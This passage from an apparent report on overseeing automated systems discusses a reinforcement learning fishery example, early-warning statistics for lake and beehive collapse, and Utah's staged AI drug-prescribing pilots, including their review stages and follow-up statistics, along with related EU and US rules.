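A learned policy can also fail when its model is correct but its goal is too short-sighted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which the stock can replace at most 1 unit a year. A policy that considers only the current year takes 1.5 units, the most allowed, and the stock disappears within about 15 years. If the stock started at its unfished level of 10 units, the catch would stay at 1.5 for 12 years while the stock fell by 85%. An overseer who watched only the catch would see no problem until it was almost too late. A fixed catch of 0.5 units, chosen without any learning, sustains the fishery.

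### Whether a better score justifies a less transparent policy

The main argument for learned policies is that good harvest strategies can be counterintuitive. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that laws and habit often limit managers to rules based on total stock size, even though many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones. They present reinforcement learning as an aid to designing rules, which doesn't require managers to let a neural network set quotas.

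The case for simple rules is that governments with competing interests have to accept the result. The formula in the Cape Town Procedure has 18 fixed settings, and CCSBT publishes them all. Takahashi and Itoh ran the code themselves and got the same 23,647 tonnes as the Australian team. The calculation has separate terms, so anyone can see that catch rates caused nearly all of the increase in the quota, and scientists knew which data to question.

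Some of these advantages don't depend on having a simple rule. Two governments could run the same frozen neural network and get the same quota, and few fishers could work through the tuna rule's statistics by hand. Researchers can also graph a network's policy when it has only one or two inputs, as both Lapeyrolerie and Montealegre-Mora did. Networks with many inputs are much harder to explain, and learning might help most in those cases.

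The choice of goal can matter more than the kind of policy. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) discusses the fishery example of Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, in which the reward is the number of fish caught, regardless of which communities get the fish or which other species die in the nets. A transparent formula with the same goal would ignore these effects too, but negotiators who have to agree on performance measures beforehand can at least object.

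The walleye results give managers no reason to accept a less transparent policy for total catch or steady catches. For large fish, a 32% gain is worth pursuing, but managers should first turn the network's strategy into a short rule that uses average weight. They could then test the rule and the network in models with different survival rates and survey errors, and consider the network only if it still did clearly better.

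## Lakes watched for signs of collapse

The tuna commission's scientists can recognise an abnormal measurement because their models predict a normal range. Most lakes have no model that good, so ecologists have looked for warnings in the daily fluctuations of simple readings, such as the amount of algae in the water. They hope to detect that a lake is losing its ability to recover while it still looks healthy, in time to stop whatever is harming it.

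People who monitor lakes most want to predict regime shifts, in which an ecosystem moves abruptly into a different and lasting state. A shallow lake may absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and stay clear, then turn green and murky. It may stay murky even if the farmers return to the amount they used before. The level of pressure (here, fertiliser) at which the lake shifts is called a tipping point.

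### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

The unproductive fish stock in the earlier example has a tipping point too, at a fixed catch of 5,000 tonnes a year. With a smaller catch, the stock settles at a size where growth replaces what the fleet takes. If a bad winter then kills a few extra fish, the stock makes up this share of the loss each year:

0.1 × √(1 − catch/5,000).

The share is 10% with no fishing, 5% with a catch of 3,750 tonnes and 1% with a catch of 4,950 tonnes. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

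Small shocks happen all the time, so an observer can estimate the speed of recovery without waiting for a bad winter. The simplest description is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise,

where x is the gap between a day's reading and its normal level, and φ is the share of the gap that remains a day later. The noise is a random daily push with a standard deviation of σ. If φ is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five days. If φ is 0.9, 59% remains.

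Two statistics reveal the change. One is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next, which equals φ. The other is the variance V, which measures how widely the readings spread. Each day the lake keeps φ² of the old variance and gains σ² from new shocks, so V settles where V = φ²V + σ², or

V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², about fourfold, although the shocks are no larger.

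A stormy summer that doubles the size of the shocks also quadruples the variance. An observer can partly rule this out by checking the autocorrelation, which bigger shocks alone don't change, and by comparing the lake with a nearby lake that has had the same weather.

### Extra bass in a Michigan lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory by pushing a whole lake into a different state. Peter Lake, in Michigan, was full of small fish and had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat them. The team added 12 bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more in July 2009. They used a neighbouring lake already dominated by bass as a reference and left its fish unchanged.

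By late August 2009, Peter Lake also had about 1,280 young bass. The small fish began to gather in shoals and then became scarce. With fewer of them eating zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, larger zooplankton became more common and the amount of algae swung up and down. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and algae.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The team calculated most of its warning statistics from daily readings over the previous 28 days. In July 2009, about 13 months before the lakes came to resemble each other, the variance was much higher than in the reference lake and the estimated recovery rate was close to zero.

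However, the 13 months run to the end of the shift, not its beginning. By early July 2009, the team had already added 27 of the 42 bass. Carpenter and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to test whether anyone could still have reversed the change. They also describe their conditions as ideal, with a slow push, frequent readings and a neighboring reference lake.

### A stopping rule for algal blooms

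Later experiments used nutrients instead of fish. Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, can multiply into blooms that use up oxygen and poison the water. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) describes a season in which researchers added 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, along with nitrogen, to Peter Lake and the darker Tuesday Lake every day. They added no nutrients to Paul Lake. They counted an alarm when the standard deviation or autocorrelation of a reading had risen more than two standard deviations above its value in Paul Lake.

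Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days, and both statistics had given strong signals more than 55 days before the bloom. In Tuesday Lake, the autocorrelation rose after about 14 days, but the standard deviation didn't rise until day 80 and no cyanobacterial bloom followed. The team counted both forecasts as correct. That result depends on requiring both signals, because the autocorrelation alone would have given a false alarm in Tuesday Lake.

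A team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia then attached an action to the alarm. In the experiment that *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports, the researchers set boundaries for the warning statistics in advance and gradually added nutrients to a lake. When the statistics crossed the boundaries, they stopped. Two other lakes provided comparisons:

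| Lake | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Nutrients until the alarm, then none | Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH fell quickly to levels like those in the unenriched lake |
| Unenriched reference | No nutrients | No induced bloom |
| Enriched reference | Nutrients throughout | A large bloom |

This is a complete stopping rule, with an early measure, a threshold and an action. The researchers chose the threshold before they could see how the season would turn out. An overseer could write the same kind of rule for a controller that adds fertiliser or fish feed.

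The enriched reference lake is the best evidence that stopping mattered, but one lake is only a rough guide to what another would have done. Peter and Tuesday Lakes had responded differently to the same daily dose in the earlier season. The experiment also had no lake where the researchers stopped according to a simpler rule, such as a limit on chlorophyll, so it can't show whether the statistics gave useful extra days or a simple limit would have worked just as well.

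The alarm came more than two weeks before the bloom, according to UVA Today's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. Carpenter told WisContext, in *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms* (2016), that the notice was two to about six weeks, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports a wider range of 1 to 61 days. Five of the six whole-lake enrichments it covers led to blooms, and at least one statistic gave notice of the peak in all but one case. Larger blooms had more warnings, so the number of alarms may help an overseer estimate how much harm to expect.

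### How often an alarm is right

The experimenters were adding nutrients on purpose, so they had good reason to expect a bloom. Most lakes won't shift in any given year. Suppose that 5% of a group of lakes are about to shift, and that a detector catches 80% of those but also gives a false alarm in 20% of the others. For 1,000 lakes, the results would be:

| | Shift follows | No shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
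| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, are right. If five in six lakes were about to shift, as in the enrichment experiments, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A manager who installs a detector because it did well in experiments may therefore get more false alarms than they expected.

A second signal of the same quality would raise the chance of a shift from 17% to 46% if its errors were independent of the first signal's errors. Variance and autocorrelation are usually calculated from the same readings, so combining them will help less than that. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, because it lowers the chance from 5% to 1.3%.

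To estimate a detector's false-alarm rate, researchers need records from lakes that did not shift. Many studies have instead started with systems known to have collapsed and looked for signals in the years before. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, explain why this is misleading. They simulated systems that changed state purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. A likely reason is that a chance collapse usually needs a run of shocks in the same direction, which looks much like slow recovery, and researchers who study only collapses select for those runs.

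### Nine lakes that nobody had manipulated

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) included lakes that had stayed stable. The researchers used long plankton records from nine lakes in several countries, averaged by month and by year. They examined phytoplankton (mainly algae) and zooplankton separately in each lake, which gave 18 cases.

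O'Brien and colleagues first had to decide which cases were critical transitions, the kind of shift that critical slowing down should precede. They looked for a sudden change over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against temperature and nutrients, and two distinct clusters of values. Four of the 18 cases met the criteria. Lake Mendota was not among them, although earlier research had identified a regime shift there. They call these classifications a best guess, since nobody can confirm the cause of a shift from monitoring records alone.

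The warning methods performed poorly even though the team had chosen the data processing that suited each one best. The most successful group of methods, which combined data from several species, classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both credible intervals included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. One common method, which calculates statistics for a single species in a moving window, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data.

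The best all-round statistic detected 70% of the transitions in yearly data but also gave false alarms in 48% of the cases without a transition. If 5% of lakes were about to shift, an alarm would raise the probability that a particular lake was about to shift from 5% to only about 7%.

These results don't contradict the Michigan experiments, because monthly averages contain far less information about recovery than daily readings from a lake that researchers are slowly pushing toward collapse. But many lake managers have only monthly data and no reference lake.

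### Shifts without signals and signals without shifts

Some shifts give no warning because the cause is too fast. If a flood washes a year's worth of fertiliser into a lake in one night, the lake never spends long near its tipping point. Carpenter and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the bass over two summers.

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that simple ecological models can approach collapse slowly without any change in the usual statistics. Recovery from a disturbance may slow in only one combination of quantities, such as the balance between young and adult fish. If the weather harms both age groups equally, it doesn't disturb that balance, and an observer who counts all the fish will see a normal recovery. Choosing the right quantity to measure requires detailed knowledge of the system, and Boerlijst and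 colleagues note that people often gain this knowledge only after the collapse.

False alarms can be just as systematic. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that whole classes of systems always show warning signals although they have no critical transition.

### Detectors trained on simulated collapses

Machine-learning researchers have tried to find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. They simulate thousands of systems, label each series of readings according to whether a tipping point follows, and train a neural network to predict the label. Thomas Bury and colleagues published an influential detector of this kind in 2021 for systems that change continuously. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to systems that change in steps, such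 as a population that breeds once a year.

Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that a similar detector, EWSNet, reliably predicted known transitions in climate records and collapsing populations. Three of EWSNet's developers then helped O'Brien to test it on the nine lakes, including cases with no transition. They tested two versions, one with rescaled training data and one without. The last column below applies the results to a group of lakes in which 5% are about to shift.

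| Version and data | Transitions detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% | 5.7% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% | 4.7% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | 2.7% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 12% |

The unscaled version raised an alarm for nearly every lake, so its high detection rate means little. The scaled version missed about nine in ten transitions. An overseer could therefore get opposite advice about the same lake depending on a technical choice made during training.

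O'Brien and colleagues deliberately used EWSNet without adapting it to each lake, although its developers recommend adapting it. This requires realistic simulated data for each lake, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a model that can produce such data might learn more from that model than from EWSNet.

Newer detectors are designed to make harder predictions. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) aims to predict when a shift will happen, even from readings taken at irregular intervals. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) applies deep learning to flickering, in which a system jumps briefly between two states before settling in the new one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments that show the water flickering between clear and murky for years before the final change. Neither 2025 detector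 seems to have had a test like O'Brien's, which included many ordinary lakes that stayed stable.

### Ten beehives in northern Italy

A November 2026 study of honeybees did include colonies that survived. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed 2018 records from ten hives. Five colonies were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35 °C in summer, so the researchers used temperature as an early measure of the colony's strength.

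They scored each statistic by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing colony at higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect statistic scores 1.

| Statistic | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average did best, but its score of 0.66 could easily be luck. With five hives in each group, a useless measure would score 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.19.

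Proverbio and colleagues also checked when an alarm based on falling average temperature would have gone off, using the threshold that best separated surviving colonies from collapsed ones. With daily averages, the alarm went off for all five surviving colonies but only three of the five that collapsed. With readings every 20 minutes, it went off for all ten. Hives cool in autumn whether or not the bees are dying, so a beekeeper would have learned little from the alarm.

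More data from each hive might not have solved the problem. In the team's simulations, a single year of readings gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. With much longer records, the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

### Lead time, data and the cost of false alarms

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to confirm the alarm, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to work. Two weeks may be enough for a reservoir manager to switch to another water supply, one of the uses Carpenter suggested to WisContext, but it is far too short to reduce manure runoff from hundreds of farms around a large lake. The overseer should also set a deadline for each predicted collapse, because a warning without one can never be proven false. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and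 tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) scores predictions by whether tipping follows within a set period.

Readings must be frequent relative to how quickly the lake recovers. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in daily readings, the correlation between readings a week apart rises from almost zero to 0.48, but the correlation between readings a month apart rises only to 0.04, which is too little to detect. The record must also be long enough. With 28 daily readings, an estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is 0.5, so a rise to 0.9 will usually stand out but a rise to 0.6 won't. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating the trade-off between missed events and false alarms before collecting data, which could keep a manager from buying sensors that can't detect the change.

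The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what people do in response. In the example with 1,000 lakes, a manager who acts on every alarm intervenes 230 times to prevent at most 40 shifts. Even if every intervention works, preventing a shift must be worth at least 5.75 times the cost of an intervention to justify acting on every alarm. That may be true of pausing a fertiliser controller for a week, but probably not of closing a fishery. A sensible compromise is to use a low alarm threshold for cheap responses, such as taking extra water samples, and a higher one for expensive responses. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* reports that these signals have yet to be used directly in management, so managers have little experience to guide them. Pace told UVA Today that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

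An automatic controller can also hide the signal. Suppose a lake's natural φ has risen to 0.9, but a controller treats the water each day and removes another 40% of the original gap. The readings will have a φ of 0.5, and their variance will look healthy too. As with the anaemia drugs, the overseer should track the corrections as well as the readings. When safe, the overseer could also pause the controller briefly and measure how quickly the lake recovers without it.

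## Utah's prescribing pilot and how fast oversight may loosen

The lake researchers stopped adding nutrients when their statistics crossed a boundary. A regulator can also start a system under close supervision and relax that supervision as evidence builds up, an approach known as staged release. In 2026 Utah began two pilots of this kind, in which AI systems prescribe drugs.

Both depend on a law that lets the state relax its rules for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant such an exemption only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees.

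### Acne prescriptions from an app

Nolla Health, a New York company, began the newer pilot on 5 October 2026. Adults in Utah answer questions about their health and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. The app then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription, all within about 15 minutes. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't improving move to one of the company's clinicians.

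*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The details below come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company.

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
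| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To reach the next stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, meaning harms such as a hospital admission. It also needs the state's written approval. (KSL describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600. The calculations below use 500.)

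The state's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), runs for 12 months and is explicitly not an endorsement. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output. This is useful when harm is slow to appear, because a patient may still have a claim months after every reviewer approved the prescription.

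### The earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions

Utah's first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with an AI system from the company Doctronic. The system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

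This pilot also has three phases. Doctors first approve every renewal, then review renewals soon after the system issues them, and finally check a random sample. Published accounts differ on the length of the first phase. According to *Utah's Experiment*, doctors review the first 250 patients, but according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. With 20 classes, the second version would require 5,000 reviews.

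On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That is a good argument for continuing the first phase, but not for moving to the second.

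After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most in cases where its system and doctors disagreed. Results for the first five months, published in May, showed the system generally agreed with doctors. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

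There was little evidence about whether patients had benefited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* schedules most outcome measures for later phases, once the pilot has provided more evidence of safety. The system will therefore gain autonomy before the state has measured most outcomes. This order is easier to defend for renewals than for new treatments, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has been taking it. However, a drug that was right last year may no longer be right for a patient whose kidneys have since weakened.

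### Mistakes that a doctor can catch immediately

A doctor who looks at the acne app's photographs and questionnaire can spot many errors the same day. The rash might be rosacea, which resembles acne but needs different treatment. The patient might be pregnant, in which case doctors avoid retinoids, a group of drugs common in acne creams. The acne might be severe enough to need tablets. Mistakes like these have almost no feedback lag, so reviewing the first 100 prescriptions before patients receive them is a sensible test for them.

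The doctors work from the same information as the AI, though. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, both reviewers may approve a retinoid. They also can't tell from the photographs whether the patient's skin will improve, or whether the patient will stop using the cream after a week because it stings.

Meeting the 95% target would also leave the true agreement rate uncertain. If doctors agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. Reviewers may also agree more often if they see the AI's choice before making their own, which may have contributed to the low override rate in the anaemia trial.

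If the two reviewers in stage one each chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, the state could compare how often doctors agree with the AI and how often they agree with each other. If two doctors choose the same cream only 80% of the time, 95% agreement with the AI would suggest that they are accepting any reasonable option they are shown.

Once stage three begins, reviewers will miss many individual mistakes. In a month with 600 prescriptions and six serious errors, a 10% sample has about a 53% chance of including none of the six (0.9⁶ = 0.53). Doctors must also review every reported side effect, which should catch some of these errors if patients report them. Each escalation takes a clinician's time in a service that costs patients $4.99 a month, so the state should look for unusually few escalations as well as unusually many.

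### Results that take twelve weeks

Trials of topical acne treatments usually measure results after 12 weeks, but the most common side effects appear sooner. Retinoids and benzoyl peroxide often make the skin dry, red and sore within the first few weeks, before the patient sees much benefit. Stage one's four-week minimum is therefore long enough to reveal most irritation in the patients who joined first.

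Other harms develop much more slowly. Topical antibiotics, for example, can encourage resistant bacteria over several months. Some possible harms cannot be detected by any pilot. *Benzoyl Peroxide and Malignancy Risk* pooled data on more than 4 million patients to examine whether benzoyl peroxide is linked to cancer.

A hypothetical example shows what would happen if oversight loosened according to patient numbers alone. Suppose 20 patients join every day:

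| Day | Patients so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | Doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance |
| 25 | 500 | Doctors start checking only a sample |
| 84 | 1,680 | The first patients reach 12 weeks |

Doctors would have relaxed their checks twice before anyone knew whether a single patient's treatment had worked. If 5% of patients developed a harm that appeared only in week 12, about 84 of the people who had already started treatment would go on to develop it.

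Nolla's minimum durations prevent this. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks together, so stage three can't start before 28 December 2026. By then, hardly anyone except the patients who joined on the first day will have finished 12 weeks of treatment. If 100 patients join at an even rate over the first four weeks and 400 over the next eight, the average patient will have been in treatment for only 5.2 weeks.

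So the loosening of oversight depends on more than patient numbers, but it doesn't have to wait for most of the results. The company's published targets concern agreement and serious harm, and none requires a certain share of patients to have clearer skin. The company does collect that information at the weekly check-ins. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that the company's monthly reports to the state include any outcomes it has observed.

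### Counting patients who are partway through

Cancer researchers have a similar problem when they look for the highest tolerable dose of a new drug. They raise the dose gradually, but a serious side effect may appear months after treatment starts. If they keep recruiting in the meantime, they could give too many people a harmful dose.

In 2000 the statisticians Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell published the time-to-event continual reassessment method, which uses incomplete results. It builds on an earlier method in which researchers first guess the risk at each dose, then update all the guesses after each result and give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target.

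Cheung and Chappell's addition was to weight each patient by the fraction of the follow-up period they have completed. If F(d) is the chance that dose d causes harm by the end of that period, and w is the fraction completed, the chance that the harm has already appeared is

w × F(d).

For a patient six weeks into a 12-week period, w = 0.5. If the dose harms 20% of patients in total, there is a 10% chance that this patient's harm would have shown by now. The researchers then find the values of F(d) that best fit the data by multiplying together wF(d) for every patient who has been harmed and 1 − wF(d) for every patient who hasn't, and choosing the values that make the product largest. (Cheung and Chappell's original version also takes account of the researchers' earlier beliefs about the risks.)

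Suppose 20 patients have received the same dose. Eight have finished 12 weeks, and one of them was harmed. The other 12 have reached week six without harm. Before the trial, the researchers guessed that this dose would harm 10% of patients and the next higher dose would harm 20%. The calculation adjusts both guesses by raising them to the same power, which is fitted to the results. The target is a 10% risk.

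| How the patients count | Estimated risk, current dose | Estimated risk, next dose | Choice for the next patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 who have finished | 12.5% | 23.4% | Same dose |
| All 20 as if they had finished | 5.0% | 12.3% | Higher dose |
| Each by the fraction completed | 7.3% | 16.0% | Same dose |

If the researchers count patients who haven't finished the 12 weeks as safe, they will raise the dose too soon. The weighted estimate counts 12 patients who are halfway through as six, which gives a rate close to one harm among 14 patients. This method uses everyone's data without treating six weeks as equivalent to 12.

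The weighted method is much faster than pausing. Suppose one new patient is available each week and the trial needs 24. If the researchers treat them in groups of three and wait 12 weeks after the last patient in each group, the trial takes 112 weeks. With the weighted method, they can treat one patient every week and finish in 35 weeks.

Pausing also delays treatment for other patients. In the hypothetical pilot with 20 patients a day, pausing after the 500th until all 500 had finished would turn away 1,680 people, though for acne a delay is mostly an inconvenience.

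### When the harm comes late

The simple weights assume that harm is equally likely to appear at any time during follow-up. If it mostly appears near the end, a patient at week six provides almost no evidence about it but still counts as half a patient. The method then underestimates the risk, especially when patients join quickly, and researchers may keep raising the dose while harm is building up in patients already treated.

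The same weights can be used to judge Utah's requirement that there be no serious adverse events. If none of n patients has been harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 500 patients who had all finished 12 weeks, that limit would be 0.6%. On the earliest date for stage three, the 500 patients in the example above would have had only as much follow-up as 217 patients who had finished all 12 weeks, so the limit would be 1.4%.

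That calculation assumes harm is spread evenly over the 12 weeks. If harm appeared only in the last two weeks, only the pilot's first 50 patients would have entered the risky period, and on average they would be halfway through it. They would count as 25 patients, so the limit would rise to about 12%, even though the record would be equally clean in all three cases.

Statisticians have proposed several remedies. Cheung and Chappell suggested adjusting the weights once researchers see when harms occur, although this can't help before the first harm appears. If doctors already expect late harm from similar drugs, they can give each patient very little weight until that patient's risky period begins. In 2008 Nebiyou Bekele and colleagues proposed a related method that pauses recruitment when the predicted risk for the next patients is too high.

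Nolla could adapt the weights to its own stages by treating the level of autonomy as the dose. But counting serious harms will work poorly for some of the drugs the company may add, such as birth control, which it told KSL it is exploring. The combined contraceptive pill can cause blood clots, but figures for women taking it usually range from only 3 to 9 clots per 10,000 women a year. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no clots among 500 women followed for a full 12 weeks. If the AI screened patients so badly that the rate doubled, the chance would still be about 81%. For birth control, the state would do better to check whether the AI refuses the pill to women with known risk factors, such as a previous clot.

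### What 12-week results would add

Waiting for results from the first 100 patients would delay Nolla only briefly. If the last of them joins at the end of week four, that patient finishes 12 weeks of treatment in week 16, four weeks after the earliest date for stage three. Doctors would have to keep reviewing every case during those four weeks, which adds 200 reviews at the example's pace of 50 new patients a week.

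The results would show whether many patients had stopped treatment, developed severe irritation or seen no improvement. They would be less useful for judging whether the AI had chosen well, because acne comes and goes, and some patients would have improved anyway. A fairer test would randomly assign patients to the AI or to a dermatologist. If about half of patients improve, a trial with 250 people in each group could reliably detect a difference of about 12.5 percentage points, but could easily miss a smaller one.

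Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Such tests are a good way to find wrong diagnoses and unsuitable drugs, but learning whether the prescriptions work requires following the patients who use them.

Everyone who joins during the first 40 weeks of the one-year agreement can finish 12 weeks of treatment before it expires. The state could therefore rely mainly on results when deciding whether to extend the agreement, even if it lets the company reach stage three without them.

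### Monitoring rules in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that prescribes drugs would probably count as high-risk, because it would be a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that controls a greenhouse or chooses a fertiliser dose probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. The amount of human oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, but the Act doesn't generally require anyone to check each decision. (It does require two people to confirm matches from certain systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition.) Stage one of the Nolla pilot is stricter than this general rule, and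 stage three could probably satisfy it.

Users of high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That covers a 12-week acne treatment, but someone investigating a death three years after a treatment decision might find that the log no longer exists. For slow processes, the overseer should keep logs for at least as long as the feedback lag.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, set most of its high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's protections for medical devices may therefore not apply until August 2028, although the EU's medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

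In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the test must achieve. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The changes must generally keep the device within its intended use, so removing the doctor from a system approved only to advise doctors would probably need a new application.

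Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning that their device may have been responsible. For some devices, the agency can also order a follow-up study lasting up to three years. These rules work best when somebody connects the harm to the device. If a patient develops a problem eight months after an AI prescribed a cream, the doctor who treats the problem may never ask who prescribed the cream.

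Utah can waive only its own rules, and its agreement with Nolla leaves the company responsible for any federal permissions it needs. No general EU or US rule requires outcomes to arrive before a system gains autonomy. Both sets of rules require evidence before release and monitoring afterwards, and leave the timing of later steps largely to the manufacturer's plan and the regulator's judgement. The FDA could make 12-week results a condition in a particular company's change plan. Utah could also require them without a new law, because the agreement allows changes to Nolla's safety plan if all the parties sign them, and stage three can't begin without the state's written approval.
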